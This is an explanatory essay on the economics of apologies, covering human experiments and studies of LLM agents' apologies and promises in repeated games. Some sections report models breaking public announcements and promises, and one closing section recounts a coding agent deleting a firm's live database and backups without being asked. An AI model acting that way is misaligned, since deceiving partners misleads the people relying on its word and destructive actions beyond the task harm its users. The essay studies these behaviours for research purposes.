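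The same division appears in how people judge job applicants. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which volunteers watched an interview with a candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. The candidate earned more trust by apologising than by denying the accusation when it was one of incompetence, but denial worked better when it was one of dishonesty. An apology for incompetence admits a fault that the person can correct, but admitting dishonesty confirms the employer's worst fear.

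Offenders in the quiz game seem to have understood what an apology was worth. When victims could punish, 41% of offenders apologised, and when victims couldn't, only 9% did. Many of the apologies must have been false. Second players answered only 68% of the questions correctly after their partner had helped them, while other players could solve about 85%, so roughly half of the wrong answers were probably deliberate. Fischbacher and Utikal calculate that the second player's most profitable course was to answer wrongly on purpose and then apologise. Players who did this are the fake apologisers of the previous section, and they did well because they never met the same victim twice.

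### Promises after broken trust

Victims who will deal with the offender again need to know how the offender will behave next time, and an apology for the past doesn't give them that information. Economists study this with the trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee, the money grows, and the trustee decides how much to return. According to Fischbacher and Utikal, Schweitzer and colleagues found in a repeated version that after a trustee had behaved badly, an apology restored trust only if it came with a promise to behave better.

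In other experiments, free apologies did help. Ohtsubo and Watanabe report that Ho found a positive effect of free apologies in a trust game and no significant effect of making them more costly. They also describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma by Bottom and colleagues, in which a free apology helped a little and a costly one helped more.

In Schniter, Sheremeta and Sznycer's *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies*, trustees first made non-binding promises about what they would return. Investors then decided whether to invest, and trustees decided what to give back. The researchers then announced an unexpected second game and let each trustee send one message before it began. A companion paper, Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), *Predictable and Predictive Emotions*, reports that people who had broken trust often used free promises and apologies effectively to regain it. This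 is surprising in theory, because the players were strangers and the second game was the last.

*The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012) tested apologies and promises separately in a trust game and found that the effect of one depended on whether the other was present. An experiment that offers only an apology, or only an apology and promise together, can't show that dependence. This makes the results above hard to compare, because some researchers let people write their own messages and others supplied the wording.

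### An online shop and a ride-hailing company

Two field experiments offered real customers words or money, and their results seem to contradict each other.

Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (*The Power of Apology*, 2009) worked with a firm that made more than 10,000 sales a month on eBay's German site. At the time, buyers could withdraw a neutral or negative rating of a seller if both sides agreed. Between November 2007 and April 2008, the firm wrote to ask all 632 buyers who had left it such a rating to withdraw it. It offered some an apology, some 2.50 euros and some 5 euros. The larger sum was more than a fifth of the average purchase price of 23.20 euros.

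Of the buyers who received the apology, 44.8% withdrew their rating, compared with 19.3% of those offered the smaller sum and 22.9% of those offered the larger one. The difference between the two payment groups could be due to chance. Buyers who had spent more were less likely to accept money, while the apology worked equally well at all prices. They seem to have compared a payment with what they had lost, but not to have judged an apology in that way.

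However, the e-mails differed in more than the offer. The apology gave a reason for the problem, such as a manufacturer sending the wrong goods, and presented the delay as outside the firm's control. The offers of money contained neither an apology nor an explanation and asked for the buyer's bank details. No group received both an apology and money, or a plain request. A polite excuse therefore beat a blunt attempt to buy back a rating, so the percentages are weaker evidence against compensation than they appear. The result also fits poorly with Ho's ranking in VoxEU, which describes "it wasn't my fault" as perhaps the least effective apology unless the speaker can prove it.

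Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers in 2017. A separate analysis had shown that riders spent 5–10% less on Uber after a very late trip than similar riders whose trip was on time. Customers in six large markets entered the experiment when their ride was among the latest 5% for the city, usually 10 to 15 minutes or more behind the original estimate. An hour after the ride, Uber e-mailed every group except the control group. Four of the eight groups got a $5 coupon, one of them without an apology. The other e-mails contained a basic apology, an apology that admitted Uber's estimate was wrong, or an apology that promised to do better.

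The table gives the estimated change in spending compared with the control group, after subtracting the value of any coupons. The standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points, so differences of one point may be due to chance.

| What the rider received | After 7 days | After 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Apology admitting a wrong estimate | +0.6% | −0.6% |
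| Apology promising to do better | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Promise and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

An apology alone had no measurable effect in the first week, and its effect became more negative over the following months. The coupon raised spending a little, and adding an apology to it made no clear difference. The best treatment raised spending by 1.5%, which recovered only part of what the late ride cost Uber, between 15% and 30% if the 5–10% estimate applies to the same period.

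These effects are small and depend on the statistical analysis. Before Halperin and colleagues adjusted for the riders' earlier habits, average first-week spending was $45.42 in the control group, $45.74 with the coupon, $45.75 with an apology and $45.65 with both. Customers opened only about 30% of the e-mails, so the wording could have had a larger effect on people who read it than these averages suggest.

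A coupon might bring customers back simply because it is a discount. To test this, Halperin and colleagues used another Uber experiment, which sent $5 coupons at random times. Among 27,203 riders in the combined data, the random coupon did 8.3% worse than the one sent after a late ride. They take this as a sign that customers saw the timely coupon as making amends. But riders could use the random coupon several times in one week, and the late-ride coupon only once in three months. Someone who would have travelled anyway could therefore claim several random-coupon discounts, which lowers net spending without any loss of goodwill.

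Better support comes from an independent experiment at the ride-sharing company Via, which Halperin and colleagues also describe. A $5 coupon after a bad ride increased net spending. Neither a coupon at a random time nor an apology without a coupon had a significant effect. Via's coupons helped only after late pickups, not after late arrivals, which were the problem at Uber.

### Why words won in one case and money in the other

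Forgiving the eBay seller took one click. The buyer had already received or lost the goods and never had to deal with the firm again. A rider who forgives Uber has to risk another late trip. Halperin and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the difference, since customers give up relatively little by changing a rating. The laboratory experiments can test the idea because they also vary in how much the victim gives up by forgiving.

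| Experiment | What the victim decided | Risk in forgiving | What free words did | What a cost or payment did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abeler and colleagues | Whether to withdraw a bad rating | None | Worked better than money | Worked less than half as often |
| Fischbacher and Utikal | Whether to punish | None, as punishing costs points | Reduced punishment if the harm was ambiguous | A small fee added nothing |
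| Ohtsubo and Watanabe | Whether to complain | None | 7 of 21 complained | 1 of 21 complained |
| Schweitzer and colleagues | Whether to trust again | Losing the money | Little, unless with a promise | Not compared here |
| Ho | Whether to trust again | Losing the money | Helped | A higher price added nothing significant |
| Halperin and colleagues | Whether to ride again | Another late trip | No lasting gain | The coupon helped a little |

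Free words worked best when the victim had nothing to lose by accepting them, as with Abeler's buyers and the victims in the quiz game. This matches the theory, in which a victim can reasonably believe a doubtful apology if the next betrayal would do little harm. Ho's trust game is an exception, and the trust games of Schniter and colleagues are a partial one, because people in them put money at risk after hearing only free words. Laboratory players may be more trusting than customers because the sums are small, or because a message from another person carries more weight than an e-mail from a company. Abeler and colleagues similarly think their results probably understate the effect of an apology, since one is less likely to work when it comes from a large, anonymous firm without face-to-face contact.

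The offers of money also differed. The eBay seller asked for something in return, so buyers may have seen the money as a bribe, as Halperin and colleagues point out. Uber asked for nothing in return for its coupon, but the coupon was worth something only to customers who came back. This gave riders a reason to return as well as evidence of regret, while cash gives no reason to return to a firm the buyer is finished with.

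Compensation and sincerity seem to work separately. Victims in the Japanese experiments valued an offender's sacrifice even when they gained nothing from it, so an apology can impress them without compensation. The Uber coupon worked about as well without an apology, so compensation can bring customers back without words of regret. These results are consistent if an apology has more than one effect and the experiments measured different ones.

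### Apologies that bring bad news

An apology can also tell victims about an offence they hadn't noticed or hadn't blamed on anyone. Jenkins, Fombelle and Steffel (2019), in *When Apology Isn’t the Best Policy*, give the example of a customer who may not know that an order arrived later than promised until the firm apologises. They argue that most research overlooks this problem because researchers tell volunteers about the failure before testing the apology.

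In the Uber experiment, Halperin and colleagues found that apologies did worst after moderate delays and better after shorter and longer ones. This is some evidence against the idea that apologies do harm mainly by drawing attention to delays, because they should then do the most harm after the shortest ones. The researchers' explanation is that riders blame a slight delay on chance and an extreme one on traffic or weather, so both leave room for doubt about the company. A moderate delay, they argue, looks like poor service, and an apology can do little to change that view. However, all the riders were late enough to notice, so the experiment doesn't test whether apologies do harm by drawing attention to failures that customers might otherwise miss.

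The choice is most serious in medicine, where a patient may not know that a bad outcome came from an error. Doctors often avoid apologising for fear that a patient will use the apology in court. For this reason, 36 US states had passed laws that keep such apologies out of evidence by the time Ho wrote the column quoted in Boing Boing's *Economics of apologies* (2014). The laws' premise is that patients sue mainly out of anger, sometimes because nobody apologised. Ho and Elaine Liu compared changes in malpractice claims between states that passed these laws and states that didn't. They concluded that doctors' apologies affect patients' willingness to sue, and they favoured this premise.

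Using claims records from a large malpractice insurer, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found in 2019 that apology laws did not reduce doctors' liability, and that doctors who don't regularly perform surgery became more likely to be sued. An apology may calm a patient who already knows about the mistake but alert one who doesn't. This could explain the difference between specialties if patients usually recognise surgical errors more easily.

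Both comparisons estimate the effect of apologies from the laws, without data on the apologies themselves. The laws may change both how often doctors apologise and what an apology is worth. A doctor who apologises without legal protection takes a risk, and patients can treat that risk as evidence of sincerity. Once the law removes the risk, careless doctors can apologise as safely as careful ones, and a patient learns less from hearing an apology. A law that makes apologies more common could therefore make each one less persuasive, even if every patient already knows what went wrong.

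### Content, cost and number of uses

The quiz game gives the most detailed evidence on the content of apologies. Nineteen independent raters sorted the messages that offenders had written freely. Only messages that both accepted blame and expressed regret made punishment measurably less likely; regret alone, blame alone, jokes and pleas for mercy did not. Few offenders stated outright that they had meant no harm, and most who wanted to convey this gave the answer they had thought was right. The three wordings tested at Uber produced no reliable differences. Accepting blame may matter less in a company's e-mail, or too few recipients may have opened the messages (30%) for its effect to show.

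People can gain by apologising even when they aren't at fault. The Behavioural Insights Team describes research by Alison Wood Brooks in which people trusted someone more after an apology for something outside that person's control, such as a delayed train. Such apologies show sympathy, and they can't be false confessions because nobody suspects the speaker. Firms may also gain by taking the blame. Boing Boing's extract cites a study in which companies that admitted responsibility for poor earnings had higher share prices a year later than those that didn't, but Ho warns that this is only a correlation. Better-run companies might be more willing to admit mistakes.

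The laboratory results on cost look less contradictory when the price of an apology is compared with what the offender gained. In the quiz game, an offender saved 40 points by answering wrongly, and a message cost 5. The models in the previous section predict that such a low price will not deter fake apologies, which would explain why victims didn't find the paid messages more credible. In Ohtsubo and Watanabe's division of 1,000 yen, the partner kept 300 yen more than an equal share and then apparently paid 500 to apologise, more than the gain, and victims were impressed. Neither group of researchers varied the price enough to find the point at which victims begin to respond, and comparing two different games can't establish it.

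The only large test of repeated apologies comes from Uber. Halperin and colleagues sent a second apology to half of the riders who had a second late trip, and a third to half of those who had a third. The first apology with a coupon raised net spending by about 2% in the following week. The second had no significant effect compared with sending no new apology after a second late trip. The third lowered spending compared with stopping at two apologies. After the third apology, riders also took fewer trips and spent less before any discount, so the cost of the coupon doesn't explain the fall. Apologies without a coupon had no significant effect at any stage.

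Riders learn about a company from experience, which would explain why each apology tells them less, but not why a third one does harm. Halperin and colleagues explain the harm by treating an apology as an implied promise. After a bad ride, a customer could in effect offer the company a choice. If it apologises, the customer stays for now but leaves after the next failure. If it doesn't, the customer judges it on its overall record. Only a reliable company can accept the stricter terms, because it seldom fails. The apology is then believable even though it is free, because a company that breaks the promise loses the customer.

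This bargain has the weakness that Farrell and Maskin found in Grim Trigger. A company that accepts the stricter terms has shown it is reliable, so a customer who leaves after one more unlucky failure gives up a good supplier. Both sides would gain by overlooking the failure. Halperin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that customers carry out the threat out of emotion.

The evidence for the implied promise is suggestive but incomplete. The apology that promised to do better has the lowest figures in the table of Uber results, both with and without a coupon, as the theory predicts. But the gaps between the three wordings are within the margin of error. The repeat experiment divided up the group that had received the explicit promise, so it tested what happens when a company repeats a promise it has failed to keep. Repeating a plain apology might do less harm.

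A promise can restore trust that an apology alone would not, as in Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game, but it is the riskiest thing to offer for an offender who may slip again, because the victim will judge later behaviour against it. Halperin and colleagues advise firms that the safest remedy is a plain discount on a future purchase. A player in a repeated game can similarly compensate the victim for the last defection without making any claim about future moves.

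## Testing whether an AI agent's apology predicts what it does next

A language model can easily write a convincing apology, so an AI agent that receives one has to guess, like Ben, whether the sender will cooperate in the next round. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) compared the apologies of four commercial models with their next moves. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. The Anh Han, one of the paper's senior authors, also worked on the models of priced apologies described earlier.

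### How the experiments worked

The researchers told two agents, both running the same model, how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended, rather than waiting for one to wrong the other. Either both had cooperated, both had defected, or one had exploited the other. Each trial then had three steps.

1. Each agent decided whether to apologise, without knowing what the other would decide. An agent that apologised wrote a message of up to 30 words. Every agent also picked a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse, trust repair and politeness.
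2. The researchers showed both agents each other's decisions, messages and reasons.
3. In a new prompt, each agent chose to cooperate or defect in the next round, and the trial ended.

The agents received penalty points, so lower scores were better. The researchers used three sets of penalties.

| Penalty set | Both cooperate | One exploits the other | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2 each | 0 for the exploiter, 10 for the victim | 6 each |
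| Mild | 2 each | 0 for the exploiter, 10 for the victim | 8 each |
| Harsh | 5 each | 0 for the exploiter, 10 for the victim | 8 each |

In the harsh set, the pair's penalties add up to 10 whether both cooperate or one exploits the other. An agent could exploit its partner, accept punishment in the next round and end up no worse off than if it had cooperated, so one round of penance can't deter deliberate defection there.

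In the first experiment, apologising carried no penalty. In 480 records, the prompt described only how the last round had ended. In another 7,680, it also described the round before that and who had apologised after it. In the second experiment, which had 480 records, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The two experiments produced 8,640 records in total, each covering two agents, with ten repeats of every combination of conditions.

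### Who apologised, and for what

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely when they had cooperated. With the longer history in the prompt, GPT-5.5 apologised 95 percentage points more often after exploiting its partner than after being exploited. The gap was 97 points for Gemini and only 14 for Claude. Mistral apologised 11 points less often after exploiting its partner than after being exploited, but without the longer history it apologised every time in both situations.

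Whether Claude apologised depended heavily on earlier apologies. After exploiting its partner, it apologised in about 70% of trials if both agents had apologised the time before, but in only 23% if it alone had done so. Earlier apologies had little effect on whether GPT-5.5 apologised, and the researchers detected no effect on Gemini.

An apology can help predict the sender's next move only if the sender sometimes doesn't apologise. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after nearly every defection, so their partners could learn no more from an apology than from knowing which model they faced.

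### Whether cooperation followed a free apology

Claude and Mistral were silent often enough to allow a comparison. The table combines the trials with and without the longer history.

| Model | How the last round ended | Cooperated next after apologising | Cooperated next without apologising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | It exploited its partner | 73% | 41% |
| Claude | Both defected | 79% | 51% |
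| Claude | Its partner exploited it | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral | Both defected | 49% | 94% |

An apology from Claude predicted a higher chance of cooperation when it had something to apologise for, but a lower chance when it didn't. After mutual defection, Mistral was more likely to cooperate if it said nothing than if it apologised. After being exploited, it apologised almost every time but cooperated in only 20% of trials.

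The agents' stated reasons didn't help much in predicting cooperation either. In trials where an agent had exploited its partner and gave trust repair as its reason, 74% of Claude's led to mutual cooperation, but only 23% of Mistral's did.

GPT-5.5 cooperated in 96% of the trials in which it had exploited its partner and apologised, and Gemini in 99%. Their victims cooperated less often, in 66% and 46% of trials. Ufeoshi and colleagues treat this as a failure to reciprocate, but contrite tit-for-tat also requires the offender to cooperate at this point while the victim defects once. A tit-for-tat feud begins the same way. A second round would show whether the victim had punished once or started a feud, but the trials ended after the first.

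### When the agents could pay

In the second experiment, a payment raised the apologiser's penalty and lowered the partner's by the same amount. The next table covers the 30 trials per model in which the agent had exploited its partner.

| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Payer cooperated next | Victim cooperated next | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 | 29 | 29 of 29 |
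| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 5 | 6 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 18 | 1 | 1 of 30 |

A payment deters fake apologies only if it exceeds the offender's gain from defecting, which is 2 points in the conventional and mild sets and 5 in the harsh one. The average payment exceeded that gain in two of the three sets, but Mistral agents that paid still defected in 12 of 30 trials, and Claude agents that paid defected in 9 of 14.

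Claude's paid apologies led to mutual cooperation less often than its unpaid ones, which succeeded in 9 of 16 trials. If paying made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance in about one in fourteen experiments of this size. The result is a reason to doubt that paying helped, but only weak evidence that it reduced cooperation.

Gemini's results look most like an effect of payment. All 22 offenders that apologised without paying cooperated next, but only 4 of their victims did, compared with all 8 victims that received a payment. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in ten thousand times. Within each penalty set, every offender received the same prompt, so random variation in the model's output decided which of them paid. This makes the comparison closer to a randomised experiment than it first appears. However, the wording varied along with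 the payment. One paying agent wrote that it was "sharing the penalty equally", while one that did not pay wrote that it couldn't take on extra points.

Refusing to pay may have counted against the second agent. Victims of Gemini cooperated in 46% of trials after an apology in the first experiment, when nobody could pay, but in only 18% after an apology without payment in the second. Similarly, people in Fischbacher and Utikal's quiz game punished silence more when the offender could have apologised. For GPT-5.5, the share of victims that cooperated rose from 66% in the first experiment to 97% in the second, when almost all of them received a payment. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, most trials in the first included the longer history.

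Mistral was the only model to transfer points after mutual defection. It did so in all 30 trials, giving 2 points on average, but mutual defection followed in 21 of them. Its partner ran the same model and was in the same position, so the partner probably gave about as much, and the two transfers would largely have cancelled out. After being exploited, Mistral apologised and chose to compensate in every trial, but it always transferred zero because the rules capped a transfer at the partner's own penalty, and an exploiter's penalty is zero.

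### Messages that called defection "cooperation"

The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and some agents mixed them up. After being exploited, Mistral said in all 30 trials that it was offering compensation to encourage both sides to choose Option A. It then chose Option A every time, while its partner chose Option B in 21 trials.

In 13 trials of the same experiment, Claude apologised after a round in which it had cooperated, and all 13 ended in mutual defection. In one of them, both agents had just cooperated, and Claude suggested "cooperating with mutual OptionA next round" to reduce their penalties. In another trial, after exploiting its partner, Claude recommended Option A, transferred two points and defected.

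An agent that proposes Option A as the cooperative move and then chooses it keeps its word but is mistaken about the game. A misreading would also explain the odd apologies. If Claude took Option A for cooperation, it would have reason to apologise after both agents chose Option B, because the round would look like mutual defection. In the first experiment, Claude apologised after mutual cooperation only under the harsh penalties, where each agent loses 5 points by cooperating and the result looks less like success. But Ufeoshi and colleagues point out that the agents could see the payoff table. The researchers can't tell whether the agents misread it, chose moves that didn't match their messages, or used the language of cooperation to persuade.

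One exchange shows a different kind of misunderstanding. Claude proposed Option B and its partner proposed Option A, but their messages crossed, and each then chose the option the other had suggested. A measure that compares an agent's words with its own next move counts this as two broken proposals.

Follow-through therefore needs two scores, one for whether the agent did what it said and one for whether it cooperated. An agent that scores well on the first and badly on the second needs a clearer description of the game, and raising the price of an apology would not help.

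### What the design leaves open

The agents chose whether to pay and how much, so a payment always came with whatever else that agent had written. No group received the same message with and without a payment. The researchers also ran no trials without an apology stage, so it is impossible to tell whether GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which apologised after almost every defection, would have cooperated just as often without apologising.

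Each model met only copies of itself, so Mistral's payments, which almost never led victims to cooperate, went only to other Mistral agents. Of the 60 exploited Mistral agents, 59 defected next, compared with 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and 2 for GPT-5.5. Payments from Mistral to GPT-5.5 might have worked well, while payments in the other direction might have failed.

The payments also had no consequences. The researchers showed the agents the adjusted penalties, but the trial ended after the next move, and nothing later depended on them. An agent that paid was doing something closer to saying it would pay, so even a high price would not deter a fake apology.

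Another difficulty is that the researchers prompted the model separately for its apology and its next move, and the prompt for the move included a written record of what had happened. When choosing its move, the model could therefore read that it had paid, but had no access to whatever led it to pay. The experiment measures how a model acts after reading its own apology, and an agent that keeps its plans in memory between rounds could behave differently.

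### Announcements and actions in other experiments

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also compared models' messages with their moves, but outside the setting of apologies. In *When Agents Lie*, they put five agents in a group for ten rounds and had each write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. In one, the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner is tempted to order the expensive meal.

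How often a model broke its announcements depended on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma and 15.3% in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group. Claude ranged from 0% to 61.9% and Llama from 10.2% to 98.6%. A test of apologies in one game is therefore weak evidence of a model's honesty in another. In the conditions where models broke the most announcements, their private plans already included the deviation more than 90% of the time.

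Breaking an announcement also did not always harm anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which earned the group almost the highest shared payoff. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time in the first round. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive meal. Their trust scores for each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs did not change, so trust in an agent's words can recover without any recovery in cooperation.

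Mixed groups did worst when one model took announcements more seriously than the others. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points a round, against 2.37 for each of the others. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02. Llama tended to match what the others announced, but they ordered the expensive meal anyway. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, made it worse off. An agent like this would probably be easy to fool with a fake apology.

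Agents also often break promises when they meet only once. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine leading models broke public promises in about 56.6% of scenarios, and that most of the models did so without stating that they were breaking a promise.

Messages can change behaviour even when nobody checks whether they are true. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play ten-round games with and without a free one-sentence message before each round. The agents switched moves between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rate fell by 45.8 percentage points. Cooperation and average payoffs also rose.

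Part of the messages' effect did not depend on their content. In a follow-up that replayed past games with altered messages, the partner's real message reduced the expected switching of Alibaba's Qwen model by 12.9 points, while unrelated filler text reduced it by 7.4. Comparing an apology with silence would therefore combine the effect of the apology's content with the effect of receiving any text.

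Lorè and colleagues also found that Qwen, playing without messages, switched moves after every round in 91.5% of its games. It did this even in a game where cooperating is always the better choice. In most of those pairs, both agents made the same move each round, whereas in a tit-for-tat feud they would take turns defecting. Someone who looked at only one agent could easily mistake this switching for retaliation.

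Among people, the content of a message may also reveal little when cooperation is already common. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against AI. In games with repeated messages, participants cooperated 87.1% of the time right after a message that proposed cooperation, only 2.5 percentage points more than after other messages.

### How models recover from a slip

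A model's moves after a defection, apart from any messages it sends, show how well it would restore cooperation after an accidental one. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) measured these moves directly in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, and Ufeoshi and colleagues borrowed their method. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, told each model how the last round had ended, and asked for its next move 50 times for each possible outcome.

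All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Their answers after the other outcomes let us calculate what would happen if two copies of a model were cooperating and one defected by accident. The last two columns show the average result if no further errors occurred.

| Strategy | Cooperated after exploiting its partner | Cooperated after being exploited | Rounds from the slip until both cooperate | Points the pair loses |
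|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat | always, after a slip | never | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 27 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 9.5 | 26.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | never | 1 a round |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | never | 4 a round |

The figures for GPT-5 assume that it always cooperates after mutual defection, like both strategies that Pal and colleagues compare it to. Llama takes slightly longer than GPT-5 to recover but loses fewer points, because it rarely goes through mutual defection first. GPT-4o never returns to cooperation. Pal and colleagues write that GPT-4o and Gemini show "no remorse" after exploiting a partner.

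Claude Sonnet 4's result is the most surprising. The model plays Forgiver, which did so well in Zagorsky and colleagues' turn-taking game but falls into the same alternating feud as tit-for-tat when both players move at once. The feud never appeared in the games between models. In ten-round games where the agents didn't know which round was the last, every model cooperated in every round, so there was nothing to repair. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in games with the same payoffs and free messages, where cooperation rates were 89–95% through round 15.

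High cooperation between models is poor evidence that they can recover from an accidental defection. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of social dilemmas, models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. According to Shi and colleagues, GPT-4 defected permanently after a single bad interaction in the experiments in *Playing repeated games with large language models*.

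These strategies are also easy to change. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to almost constant defection. *The Memory Curse* (2026) links longer recall to less cooperation, although some models in the study used cooperative moves as signals to repair trust.

Besides a return to cooperation, repair can show in how much the injured side spends to protect itself, which Chen (2026) measured in *Trust Between AI Agents*. In each game, four agents need a four-part password to escape a room. An agent can spend a coin to check one part, and an agent that submits a wrong password dies. Three agents ran the same model, while a script controlled the fourth and made it give wrong answers in certain games. Chen compared how many checks the model made with and without memory of earlier games.

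When the fourth agent was reliable, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. When it failed, checking rose again, then fell more slowly than it had the first time. The timing of failures mattered more than their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the agent that had failed after two failures in a row, but 24% after two failures far apart, about the same as after one. An apology might restore cooperation without reducing this extra checking, and a test that only counted moves would miss it.

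### A proposed test

This proposed design combines the parts of these studies that worked with controls for their weaknesses. Pairs of agents would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.9. Payments would count towards the final scores.

After three rounds of mutual cooperation, a computer would introduce an error. In half of the games, it would reverse one agent's move and tell that agent, and both agents would see the reversed move. In the other half, it would leave the move alone but give the partner a false report of it, to test misreadings. The 2025 study *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* provides a precedent for noisy moves between language-model agents. Games with no error would show how often each model switches moves anyway.

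The computer would then choose at random what to send the partner on the offender's behalf: nothing, a neutral sentence, a fixed apology, or the same apology with a payment of 1 or 3 points. A defector gains 2 points, so one payment is smaller than the gain and the other is larger. Because the choice is random, any difference in how the victims respond is an effect of the message. The neutral sentence separates the effect of an apology from the effect of receiving any text at all.

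An assigned apology gives no information about its sender, so a second group of games would let offenders choose whether to apologize. The computer would offer each offender an apology at a random price, which the offender could accept or refuse. After each acceptance, a lottery would decide whether the offender had to pay. Comparing offenders who refused with those who accepted but didn't have to pay would show what willingness to pay predicts. Comparing the two groups that accepted would show what paying changes. Some agents would need instructions to exploit their partner, because if every offense were accidental, there would be no exploiters for the price to screen out.

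The test should pair models with each other as well as with themselves. Four models give 16 combinations of offender and victim, and only four of those pair a model with itself. Adding scripted opponents that play contrite and generous tit-for-tat would let every model face the same strategies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses fixed strategies for this reason.

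The test should include a **fake apologiser**, a script that defects in every round, sends the standard apology and pays the assigned price. Without it, a model that forgives everyone would get the best score. At a price of 1, the fake would earn 4 points a round from a victim that always forgave, and the victim would earn 1. At a price of 3, the fake would earn 2 and the victim 3, as much as it would from steady cooperation. A good victim would forgive the accidental offenders and soon stop accepting a price of 1 from the fake.

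To check that the agents understand the game, researchers would randomly swap the names of the two options between games and have each agent work out the payoffs of all four outcomes before the first round. Each agent would also write a private plan, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment, so that researchers can tell whether it broke a promise or misread the payoffs.

The test would count the rounds before recovery and the points lost, and compare both with the results for two contrite players. Recovery would begin with the first of three consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation. Both measures are needed because two Pavlov players recover as quickly as two contrite players but lose more than twice as many points.

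| Path after one slip | Rounds from the slip until both cooperate | Points the pair loses |
|---|---|---|
| Victim accepts a payment and both cooperate at once | 1 | 1 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving a third of defections | 3 on average | 3 on average |
| Pavlov | 2 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | never, without another error | 1 a round |

Payments between the players cancel out in the pair's total, so even a perfect apology can save only one round and one point compared with contrition. An apology would therefore add little for a model that can already accept punishment without being told to. Apologies would matter most for models like Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose pairs would lose about 26 points after a slip. Games that ended before the pair recovered would count as unrecovered, since leaving them out would make the slowest pairs look better than they are.

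The test would need far more games than the ten repeats per condition in Ufeoshi and colleagues' study. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in victims' cooperation from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 93 games in each group. Repeating one prompt 93 times would show only how a model responds to that prompt, so the wording should vary too.

Even then, the result would hold only for agents that treat the points as worth keeping and can't escape a bad record by returning under a new name.

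## Making an AI agent's apology cost something

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway, wiped the data and the backups. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes the account of the firm's founder, Jer Crane. Cursor was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match, and it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. It assumed, without checking, that this would affect only the test environment.

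When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a confession. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agent admitted nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it should have asked first. The outage lasted more than 30 hours and cut rental firms off from their bookings. Railway's staff restored the data from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes of talking to Crane. They also changed the system to delay deletions.

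A careless agent could have written that confession as easily as a careful one. PocketOS bore the outage and Railway did the repair, while the agent that apologized gave up nothing. A victim can learn something from an agent's apology only if it requires a sacrifice that a repeat offender would refuse.

### How people receive apologies from machines

In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) review studies published between 2020 and 2023 and list twelve components of an apology, from the word "sorry" to following through on promises. They argue that to apologise, an AI system must be able to trace the harm to its own behaviour, explain why it acted that way, and adapt what it does next. A system that apologises unprompted must also notice the failure. Cursor's confession, as the press quoted it, accepted responsibility and explained the error but offered no repair.

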